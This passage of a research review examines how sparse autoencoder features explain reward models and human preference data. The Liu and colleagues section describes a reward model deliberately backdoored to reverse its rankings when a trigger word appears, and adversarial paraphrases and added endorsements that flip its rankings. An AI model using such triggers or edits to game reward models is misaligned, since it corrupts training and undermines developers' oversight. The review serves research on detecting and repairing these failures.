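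Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features together by changing the training data. They scored each preference pair by how much the features favoured the chosen response over the rejected one, reversed the labels of a small share of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. They then evaluated these models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. At the largest share they tried, safety accuracy fell by about 20 points for both model sizes, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose by one or two points. When they selected the same number of pairs by the gap in reward, safety accuracy fell by about 14 points and chat accuracy by more than 30. Random selection barely affected safety. The pairs selected using the features therefore mattered for safety but not for chat.

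They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, score the pairs for safety without using features. Reversing the labels it selected hardly affected safety accuracy but lowered chat accuracy by up to 13 points. The features did better in this comparison, which is a version of the one missing from Riggs and Brinkmann's work. However, GPT-4o-mini is a weak baseline by 2026 standards, and the task was to select influential data rather than to explain a reward.

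In the opposite test, Shi and colleagues removed the pairs on which the features most favoured the rejected response, suspecting that many were mislabelled. Safety accuracy rose by at most 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one, and was higher than after random removal at every share of pairs they tried removing. But in the smaller model, accuracy after random removal varied by about 1.8 points depending on the share, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

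Some of the low-scoring pairs also seem to have had sensible labels. In one, a user asks how to poison the atmosphere in a story. The chosen response explains how to create tension, while the rejected one refuses, saying poisoning is harmful. A feature labelled "avoiding harmful stereotypes" favours the refusal. Removing such pairs would discard evidence that annotators dislike needless refusals. The example suggests that the feature responds partly to the wording of refusals, whether or not the request was harmful.

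Retraining tests whether the features identify influential data, but it doesn't show that the original reward model used those features to compute its scores. To test this, Shi and colleagues steered one feature associated with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. Multiplying its strength by five raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs, but only 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. This is good evidence that strengthening the feature raises the reward. The effect on chat was near zero mostly because the feature is inactive there, so multiplying other features that are equally active on the safety pairs would have been a stronger control.

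### Features behind reversed preferences

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the features associated with preference instability, a known failure in which a reward model ranks two responses correctly, then reverses the ranking after an edit that should not matter to a person. They tested four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including two recent ones that score highly on benchmarks and one that other researchers had deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when a trigger word appears.

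Three kinds of edit were used to test the reward models' rankings. In the first, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score, repeating this until the ranking reversed or 15 rounds had passed. The second added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, such as a statement that the answer was helpful and safe. The third inserted the trigger word into the prompt. On the HH data, paraphrasing reversed 31–53% of initially correct rankings, and the added statements reversed 27–76%. The trigger word reversed 92% in the model trained to respond to it.

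These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often rankings reverse in normal use. The added statements may also change a response's meaning, since a person who reads that an answer "may be harmful or misleading" might reasonably trust it less. The paraphrases are a fairer test of whether a reward model responds to wording instead of meaning.

Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the HH data for each model, and used layer 12 in their main experiments. They call a feature unstable if the difference in its strength between the two responses in a pair changes a lot after an edit. A small classifier using these differences told edited HH pairs from the originals with at least 92% accuracy for every model and type of edit. When it used raw activations instead, its accuracy on paraphrases was only 51–56%.

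This result suggests that the features make the effects of an edit easier to detect, but it has two weaknesses. First, the classifier was distinguishing edited pairs that had reversed from unedited ones, so it could have relied on GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases for one model, accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, still above the 54% from raw activations. Second, Liu and colleagues averaged raw activations over all the tokens of a response, but encoded each token into features before averaging. Some of the features' advantage may come from this order of steps, because averaging can hide a change in one token's raw activations, while a feature active on a single word still shows in its average.

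To test whether the features contribute to the reversals, Liu and colleagues selected the 200 features whose average strength rose most after an edit and set them to nearly zero. As a control, they suppressed 200 random features in the reward model with the trigger word. The table gives that model's results on the HH data as percentages of pairs.

| Edit | Reversed rankings corrected: selected features | Reversed rankings corrected: random features | Correct rankings kept on unedited pairs: selected features | Correct rankings kept on unedited pairs: random features |
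|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35.4 | 34.8 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Added statements | 50.4 | 27.0 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Trigger word | 95.1 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 |

The selected features clearly contribute to the effect of the trigger word and probably to that of the added statements. For paraphrases, suppressing these 200 features worked no better than suppressing random ones, so there is no evidence that they caused the reversals. Liu and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase makes small changes to many features, and a fixed list captures only some of those changes. The trigger word and the added statements activated the unstable features most strongly, but they found no clear pattern in which words did so in paraphrases.

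Except in the trigger-word case, suppression also reversed 8–25% of the models' originally correct rankings of unedited HH pairs. Suppressing random features reversed almost as many, so most of the reversals in that model probably did not come from the selected features. A likely cause is that Liu and colleagues did not add back the reconstruction error. Leaving it out can change the score whichever features are suppressed.

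Accuracy fell most for the reward model based on Qwen3-4B. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, it fell from 83% to about 60%. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 73% to 37%, but safety accuracy stayed above 90%. One possible explanation is that an autoencoder trained on HH conversations reconstructs safety-related text well and mathematics badly. Another is that the suppressed features help the model judge mathematics. Liu and colleagues ran the random control on a different model, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

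They had more success when they left the activations unchanged and trained a small linear layer that reads the features and adds a correction to the final score. On HH, this corrected 81–100% of the reversals caused by added statements, with little change on RewardBench 2, but only 20–65% of those caused by paraphrases. In the trigger-word model, the layer corrected 92% of the added-statement reversals when it read features and 75% when it read raw activations. The method is useful for repairing reversals but is weak evidence about their cause, because the layer learns from examples with the right answer and can offset an error without using the features that produced it. In the conference abstract of *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu and colleagues present reliance on unstable features as a hypothesis, which fits the mixed results of suppression.

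### Superficial and intended features

The evidence that superficial features affect rewards is fairly strong. Riggs and Brinkmann changed scores both by ablating features for particular phrases and by adding the phrases to responses. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for formatting in newer reward models. They wrote 500 responses in two versions, with and without Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text, and identified the features that differed most consistently between the two versions. The words were the same in both, so better content could not explain the differences. Suppressing ten of these features across six reward models raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average on a test where style favours the wrong response.

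These results also weaken Riggs's suggestion that the problem was an old, poorly trained reward model. The stronger of the two recent models that Liu and colleagues tested is 87% accurate on RewardBench 2, but adding a warning and an endorsement reversed 36% of its correct rankings on HH. Newer models may well have fewer crude preferences than the GPT-J one, but they can still have them despite better benchmark scores.

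There is less evidence for intended features, which respond to qualities that developers want to reward. Shi and colleagues show that steering one safety feature can raise scores, and their retraining results show that 32 such features can be used to find data that matters for safety. But some features that look intended may respond to superficial cues, like the one that favoured refusing to help with a story. Checking this would require pairs of examples in which the refusal is worded the same but the request differs in harmfulness.

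Part of the imbalance comes from how researchers search and test. They can delete a web address or remove bold text and leave the rest of a response almost unchanged, but making an answer less helpful changes many other things too. The choice of layers may also matter. Sun and colleagues found most formatting features in layers 1–3, but they searched only the first ten layers. This was because their autoencoders came from the underlying language model and reconstructed the reward models' later activations badly. Riggs and Brinkmann also got worse autoencoders in later layers. If judgements of helpfulness or accuracy form mainly in those layers, current autoencoders would make reward models look more superficial than they are.

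What researchers find also depends on which examples they select. Riggs and Brinkmann examined the pairs with the largest score gaps, Shi and colleagues kept only features that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety, and Liu and colleagues looked for features that changed when a ranking reversed. None of these samples can be used to estimate what share of a typical reward comes from superficial features. That would require measuring the contributions of all active features, and the remainder they don't explain, on ordinary preference pairs.

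## Reward models built as a weighted sum of features

When researchers add features to a finished reward model, part of the score usually stays unexplained, and a feature's calculated contribution may not match the effect of intervening on it. Nadaf measured this mismatch for the attention and feedforward blocks of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The rank correlation between a block's contribution to the score and the effect of swapping its activations averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so blocks with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. A developer can avoid both problems, at least in the last step of the computation, by building a reward model whose score is only a weighted sum of features. Zhang and colleagues built such a model, called SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model).

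### How SARM computes a score

SARM starts from a Llama-3 language model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues converted it in three steps:

1. They ran 50 million text sequences from a general web corpus through the model, collected the middle layer's activations at the last token of each sentence, and trained a TopK autoencoder on them.
2. They discarded all the layers above the middle one and attached the autoencoder's encoder in their place, followed by a linear head. The decoder plays no part in the score.
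3. They froze the encoder and trained the remaining language-model layers and the head on about 80,000 preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

For a prompt and response whose last token has middle-layer activations **x**, the score is

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big)$$

The head acts on the features themselves, so a response's reward is exactly the sum of the active features' contributions. With the larger language model, that sum includes at most 192 features.

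Discarding half the layers reduces accuracy only slightly. In the smaller model, which has 28 layers, attaching the encoder at layer 14 gave a score of 62.5 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at the last layer. Layer 7 was too early and gave 36.2.

### Accuracy and ablations

The larger version, SARM-4B, scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, scores 71.8 and is the most useful comparison because its developers produced the preference pairs used to train SARM. The table also includes two ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues changed one part of SARM-4B and retrained it.

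| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| Autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 68.0 | 40.6 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |

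SARM-4B beats a model nearly twice its size, but most of its lead comes from Ties, a set of prompts with several equally good answers. It does worse than Skywork-Llama-8B on safety and factuality. The comparison also lacks a baseline that puts an ordinary linear head on the activations of the same shortened language model, so we can't tell whether using features raised or lowered accuracy. The other models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and the stronger of the recent reward models in the study of reversed preferences reaches 87% on the same benchmark. Still, SARM shows that a developer can compute a reward from a few hundred features without ruining it.

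Zhang and colleagues take the 5.2-point drop with a random encoder as evidence that SARM uses the pretrained encoder's interpretable features, but it is better evidence that pretraining gives the encoder a good starting point. The model with the random encoder, whose directions had no meaning at first, still scored 68.4 and did slightly better than SARM on mathematics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar result outside reward modelling. Autoencoders with a frozen random encoder or decoder came within 5% of fully trained ones on probing and editing tests. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the features have clear meanings.

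The 2.1-point advantage of training the autoencoder on sentence endings is less certain. Zhang and colleagues give one score per configuration, and in the smaller model, changing only the dictionary size moved the overall score between 62.5 and 63.9 with no clear trend. Changing the number of active features had even less effect. The smaller model scored 62.5 with 144 active features, the number they chose, and 62.0 with 48, which would give a reader a sum with a third as many terms.

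### What keeps a feature's meaning fixed

Freezing the encoder fixes the direction to which each feature responds. It does not fix which texts produce activations in that direction, because the layers below continue to train. For an active feature, the score has two slopes:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial w_i} = z_i, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i} = w_i$$

The first slope changes the head, and the second changes the language model. Suppose a feature is initially active on discussions of privacy, and annotators tend to choose responses that contain them. The head then gives the feature a positive weight. Training can now also lower the loss by making the feature more active on any other response that annotators chose, such as one with a polite closing. No term in the loss discourages this, so the feature can gradually become a general signal of approval.

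Zhang and colleagues do not report how far SARM's features moved, but Chopra (2026) measured such changes in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra trained copies of a small Gemma 3 model on different tasks and used a frozen autoencoder to compare their features on the same texts before and after training. In three of the tasks, each with 2,000 training examples, the middle layer's activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99, but the similarity of the feature strengths fell to between 0.83 and 0.91. In a late layer, the similarity of the feature strengths fell to between 0.56 and 0.71. The late-layer figures may be the better guide to SARM, because its encoder is attached to a middle layer that has become the last layer before the head. But SARM's learning rate was a fifth of Chopra's, so its features may have moved less.

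Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, found larger changes in a model that matches images to captions. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved only 19% of the original features, and the old dictionary then reconstructed the activations worse than a vector of zeros would have. But Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found only small changes, mostly in late layers, when they trained a language model by reinforcement learning. They also trained one autoencoder on activations from every stage of training, which avoided part of the problem of an old dictionary no longer fitting.

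Developers can also constrain the changes. Morelli and colleagues add two penalties to the training loss. One penalizes changes in activations that the dictionary cannot express, and the other penalizes features that become active on an image where they were inactive before. Even a plain penalty on the size of the change in activations preserved 67% of the features. In language models, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also trains a model around a frozen autoencoder, but to match the original model's behaviour, whereas SARM has no such constraint.

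Zhang and colleagues wrote SARM's labels after training, from texts that activate the finished reward model's features, so none of this makes the labels wrong. But it does remove a reason to expect that each feature still has one meaning. Whether a feature has one meaning has to be judged from the texts.

### Comparing labels with texts

GPT-4o wrote SARM's feature labels from passages in RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs that SARM had not trained on. It also rated how consistent each feature's passages were, from 1 to 5. The paper prints ten features with three passages each. Five match human preference and have positive weights, while the other five go against it and have negative weights. The head learned those weights from different data, so the matching signs are mildly reassuring, though ten is a tiny fraction of the dictionary's 65,536 features.

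The labels of the negative features mostly fit the passages on which the features are active. A feature for harmful advice is active on passages about stealing credit card details and deleting evidence of a hack, and one for violence and crime is active on a passage about disposing of a weapon. The label "Derogatory and offensive" is an exception, because the passages for that feature include advice on living frugally under an alias.

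The positive labels are less convincing. The feature "Ethical considerations" is active on a warning about requests for sensitive information and on an offer to discuss equality and respect. Its third passage is a stock closing line: "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." GPT-4o nevertheless reported no clear deviations from the ethical theme. Two of the three passages for "Guidance and support" are also friendly sign-offs, and one for "General advice" ends by wishing the user happy reading. Another passage for "General advice", which praises some code for being reusable, also appears under "Calculations and programming".

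Most of the fifteen passages for positive features could be the last sentence of a complete answer, including the mathematical ones, which end with a result. This is partly because the autoencoder was trained on sentence endings and SARM scores the last token of a response. Still, some of these features may reward a proper ending more than ethics, guidance or mathematics. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) raises a similar concern that, in reasoning, features that separate high-reward from low-reward outputs may track whether the solution is complete.

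The difference matters to anyone using the labels. A developer would probably be pleased to read that SARM rewards ethical considerations, but might want to reduce the feature's weight on reading that it rewards an offer of further help, since a policy could learn to add the offer to every response. Riggs and Brinkmann found much the same preference for such offers in an ordinary reward model. A simple test would be to add the closing line to responses on unrelated subjects and check whether the "Ethical considerations" feature activates. Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

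The printed weights do not show how much each feature matters either. Their magnitudes are all between 0.0003 and 0.0009, but a feature's effect on the reward also depends on how strongly it activates, and the paper does not give typical activation strengths.

### Scaling the weight of a safety feature

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change SARM's preferences by hand. They used the contrastive score defined in *SAFER* to find the feature that most favoured the chosen responses in safety-related pairs, then multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, this clearly raised the rewards of good responses to safety prompts. The rewards of all other responses, including bad responses to the same prompts, hardly changed.

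In a linear head, multiplying the weight of feature *i* by *c* changes the score by

$$\Delta r = (c-1)\,w_i z_i$$

If the feature is inactive on a response, the edit leaves that response's reward unchanged. This would be true of any feature in a weighted sum, so no experiment was needed to show it. The experiment does show that the feature is often active on good responses to safety prompts and seldom active elsewhere. This means the feature doesn't merely respond to dangerous subjects, since it would then also be active on the bad responses.

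The evidence for this last point is weaker than it could be. Zhang and colleagues combined the bad responses to safety prompts with all the responses to other prompts, so a moderate rise among the bad ones could be hard to see. They also don't report whether the edit changed which responses SARM ranks first. Like the safety features found in ordinary reward models, this one may respond to the wording of refusals instead of to safety.

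The result is more useful as a demonstration of control. A developer can calculate the effect of an edit on any response in advance, without retraining the model. Nadaf's results show that this is not generally possible from contributions in an ordinary reward model. But the control covers only the last step. The sixteen language-model layers that determine whether a feature is active are as hard to interpret as those of any other reward model.

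### SparseRM

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the group that studied reversed preferences) also builds a reward model from features, but it leaves the language model unchanged and uses dictionaries that other researchers had already trained. Preference training therefore could not alter what the features respond to. For two of the three models, though, the dictionary came from the version of the language model before instruction tuning.

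They selected features by how often each was active at the last token of chosen and rejected responses:

$$\text{separation}_j = \mu_j^{\text{chosen}} - \mu_j^{\text{rejected}}$$

Here μ is the share of responses on which feature *j* is active. A feature active on 30% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones has a value of 0.2. Liu and colleagues took the 128 features with the highest values and the 128 with the lowest. They measured how far the model's activations point in each feature's direction, and trained a small neural network to turn these 256 numbers into a score.

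SparseRM is not a weighted sum of features. The activations can point partly in a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive, so the inputs to its small network are not feature strengths. The network also has a hidden layer of 512 units, so the effect of one input depends on the others, and no single weight shows whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Liu and colleagues report that SparseRM has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the four other reward models they tested. They trained all five on about 1,000 preference pairs per dataset. With a Gemma 2 model of 9 billion parameters, SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and beat most of the others on two safety datasets.

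A comparison of different inputs to the small network shows that the selected features contributed only part of that accuracy. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
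| All activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Directions chosen by their features scored 1.4 to 2.9 points higher than directions chosen at random. The feature strengths, which labels describe, did about as well as random directions. Most of the information about preference was already in the activations, and almost any 256 directions captured it.

When Liu and colleagues used SparseRM to filter training data for a policy, the resulting policies did slightly better, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, than those trained on data filtered by the model that used all activations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selected directions generalise better to text that the policy writes. They did not include random directions in this comparison, so the benefit may come from using fewer inputs, regardless of which ones.

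For TruthfulQA, they looked up the ten most prominent features and printed the labels of four, which they describe as directly associated with judging whether a statement is correct:

- concluding or summarizing statements
- negation or disagreement
- joking, kidding, pranks and fooling
- wrong or untrue remarks

Only the last of these is clearly about correctness. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a common misconception, so the true answer is often a denial. A feature for negation can therefore separate true answers from false ones on this dataset without tracking truth, and it would rank a pair wrongly whenever the false answer is the denial. The features for jokes and conclusions may also reflect how the answers are phrased. The labels are still informative because they give a reader reason to doubt that a score of 93.6% measures a sense of truth. But Liu and colleagues present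 them as an explanation of why SparseRM works, and they did not test that explanation on pairs where the false answer contains the negation.

### Whether the formula is an explanation

SARM's formula shows exactly which features raised a score, by how much, and what will happen if a developer changes a weight. Describing what the model rewards also requires labels for the features, and these can be wrong even though the formula is exact.

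Researchers have met this problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then compute an answer from those predictions alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, *C_i* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ_i* is the model's representation of it, and *Y* is the answer. In SARM's case, the "Ethical considerations" feature would leak if its strength predicted which response people prefer better than the response's actual ethical content does. A closing line that also activates the feature could have this effect.

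Accuracy cannot rule out leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained several image classifiers after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carried no information about the image or the answer. Accuracy fell to around chance for most of them, as it should have. One classifier, which computes its answer from continuous concept activations, remained almost as accurate as before, so its accuracy did not depend on its concepts being named correctly.

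Developers can instead decide what the features should mean before training them. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) trains a reward model on concepts that annotators have labelled, and chooses which labels to collect so that fewer are needed. *BiasReducer* (2026) keeps a sparse autoencoder but trains selected features to represent attributes such as length, sycophancy and confidence, because sparsity alone does not determine which feature represents which attribute. Both methods give better grounds for naming the features, though *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurately predicted concepts can leak, meaning that their values carry information beyond the concept itself. Both methods also require someone to think of the concept beforehand. SARM's features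 could in principle reveal a preference that nobody had thought to look for, which is the main reason to accept their less reliable labels.

The most direct way to test whether the labels explain SARM's scores would be to see whether they help people predict those scores. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this. Participants would see two new responses, along with the features' labels and weights, and predict which response SARM will score higher. They should not see each feature's contribution to a response, because they could add up the contributions to get the exact score without understanding the labels. One comparison group should see the responses alone, because people can often guess a reward model's choice by picking the better answer. Another should see the same labels shuffled among the features. The most informative pairs would be those on which SARM disagrees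 with human annotators, since a participant who relies on common sense will get them wrong.

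## What features show in human preference data

Researchers can also describe annotators' choices without examining a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven preference datasets by training a sparse autoencoder with only 32 features on the text of each dataset's responses. The results describe what annotators favoured, and so what a reward model might learn from them.

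### Measurable and expressed preferences

A dataset can show annotators' preferences only about things that differ between the two responses in a pair. If both responses always take a secular view, the choices can't show whether annotators prefer secular answers to traditional ones. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for features that vary within pairs and "expressed preferences" for features that predict which response annotators chose. Emoji use is a measurable preference if one response often contains emojis and the other doesn't. It is also an expressed preference if annotators choose responses with emojis more often, or less often, than those without.

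What a dataset can measure depends heavily on how its developers produced the responses. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment both had instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and many of its features concern whether a response engages with the question, for example by discussing abortion or declining to. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with "diverse values", and the features concern content, such as sustainability, luxury or tradition. A developer can find out what a dataset can measure before paying for any labels.

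The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Movva and colleagues subtract response B's numbers from response A's and train the autoencoder on the differences. About four features are active per pair. A positive strength means that A has more of the feature, and a negative one means that B does.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it.
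3. A logistic regression estimates the feature's effect on the annotators' choices:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z_j* is the feature's strength and *ℓ* is the difference in word count, which the regression includes because annotators often favour long responses. Each feature has its own regression, which controls only for length, so the coefficients of two features that tend to occur together can both reflect the same effect.

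Movva and colleagues convert each coefficient into a change in win rate, which is response A's predicted chance of beating response B when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more. A change of −31 points for refusals therefore means that a refusal wins about 35% of the time and loses about 65% of the time against a response of the same length that doesn't refuse.

The 32-feature dictionary is much smaller than those in the reward-model studies, which have at least 16,384 features. Two responses to the same prompt differ in relatively few ways, and larger dictionaries had a higher share of redundant features without predicting choices any better. But they also captured real differences between responses that the smaller ones left out. On Community Alignment, a 128-feature dictionary had 72 distinct features with acceptable labels, while the 32-feature dictionary had 24.

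### What annotators favoured

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, so their findings mostly concern tone, format and values. The table gives some of the larger effects, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena (votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
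| | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses narrative prose, not lists | −48 |
| | Answers directly with practical suggestions | +36 |
| | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
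| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 |

Annotators preferred direct answers and structured formatting across datasets, as earlier research also found. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some conflicted. Arena users voted against refusals, while HH annotators disfavoured responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests. The Arena refusal feature was strongest on pairs where one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe response in those pairs. Arena users also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual content, even after Movva and colleagues excluded every pair containing an explicit refusal.

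Each dataset has its own dictionary, so a feature in one has no exact counterpart in another. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge 12 features on 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH. An informal tone helped on Arena, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 features. Developers often mix such datasets to train one model, and the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

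A feature's effect on preferences doesn't explain why annotators chose as they did. Community Alignment's annotators penalized mentions of sustainability, probably because they found them irrelevant rather than because they were indifferent to the environment. Of these annotators, 75% place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one of Movva and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help building a website, and the losing response begins with the environmental impact of being online. A reward model could still learn a general penalty for mentioning sustainability and apply it to questions about climate policy.

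An average effect can also hide disagreement among annotators. Prose has the largest negative effect on preference in the Community Alignment dataset, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer prose to lists. Letting the effect of this one feature vary by annotator slightly improved predictions of each annotator's other choices.

### How much a short list explains

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features together predict annotators' choices. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the full embeddings and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the best achievable result. They report these figures for five of the seven datasets.

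| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% is the average of the five shares, and the ratio of the average gains is 65%. By either measure, a list that a person can read in a few minutes captures about two-thirds of the predictable signal, which is a lot for four active features per pair.

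About two-thirds of the missing signal is absent from the embeddings, so a better autoencoder could not recover that part. Movva and colleagues suggest that the features may miss qualities that depend on the prompt, such as whether an answer is correct. Adding the prompt alone to the embeddings hardly helped on average, but adding interactions between prompt and response raised the AUC on HH from 0.647 to 0.674.

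HH is also the dataset used for the GPT-J reward model and much of the work on reversed preferences described earlier. The short list of 24 labelled features is therefore least informative about the data that researchers have used most to look for features inside reward models. It omits most of what a reward model learns from HH.

### Whether the labels fit

Movva and colleagues checked each label by having GPT-5-mini judge which response fitted it better in 300 new pairs on which the feature was active. A label's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's signed strength. They kept only labels whose correlation was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features. On average 19.6 of 32 labels passed, compared with 12.7 when they labelled the embedding's most variable dimensions and 4.9 when they used principal components, a standard way of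 summarizing data with fewer numbers. This is good evidence that the autoencoder makes the embeddings easier to describe.

The test gives weaker evidence that any given label is accurate. With 300 pairs, a label can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, and the average was 0.33. Even a perfect label would score below 1, because the judge can answer only "A", "B" or "neither" while the feature's strength varies continuously. Still, many labels probably capture only part of what activates their features. The test also leaves out pairs on which the feature is inactive, so it can't detect when a label fits those pairs equally well. Movva and colleagues recommend treating labels as a starting point and reading examples across a range of strengths.

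Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The active features are clearly more relevant, but the model was instructed to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match "does not discuss AI". The check therefore supports the subjects of the labels but doesn't test whether the regression has the right sign. Annotators also tend to mention things that are in the responses, which active features describe, so an explanation can match a feature that didn't decide the choice.

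Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted people's choices. By majority, they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. They judged whether each label was clear and worth exploring, so a false label could also have been rated well.

Movva and colleagues also compared their features with Inverse Constitutional AI, a method without an autoencoder in which a language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain them. The researchers took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets, for a total of 50 per method. Choices were significantly predicted by 43 of the autoencoder features and 28 of those from Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were included in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21, although Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF. It tended to produce broad principles, such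 as answering with specifics, and it missed Arena users' preference for unsafe responses. This partly answers the reader who asked Riggs and Brinkmann whether features were necessary, at least for data. The autoencoder features revealed something important that a language model reading the pairs had not proposed.

### Reversing the labels on refusals

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned. They first trained a reward model on Arena, and it scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2. Guessing gives 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe responses. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the rest of the benchmark did not change significantly.

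The result shows that an expressed preference in the data can become a strong preference in a reward model, and that the feature can be used to find pairs that affect that preference. Unlike the similar experiment in *SAFER*, this one had no comparison with random pairs or pairs chosen by a language model. Random reversals seem unlikely to produce such a gain, but a language model asked to find refusals of toxic requests might have done as well once someone knew to look for them. Like some of the safety features described earlier, the new reward model may respond to the wording of refusals instead of to safety.

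### Whether a reward model uses the same features

Movva and colleagues state that the effects they report are correlations, so the features may not have caused annotators to choose a response. This matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because a model can learn any feature that predicts the annotators' labels, whether or not it caused their choices. But the features come from a separate embedding model, and a reward model trained on the same pairs may use them more strongly, less strongly or not at all.

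*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) found that reward models can exaggerate a weak pattern in their training data. It studied four models trained on the same preference dataset. In that dataset, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. But on pairs rewritten to differ mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time, largely because they favoured jargon much more often than the judges did. Across five such features, including length and vagueness, the average correlation with preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

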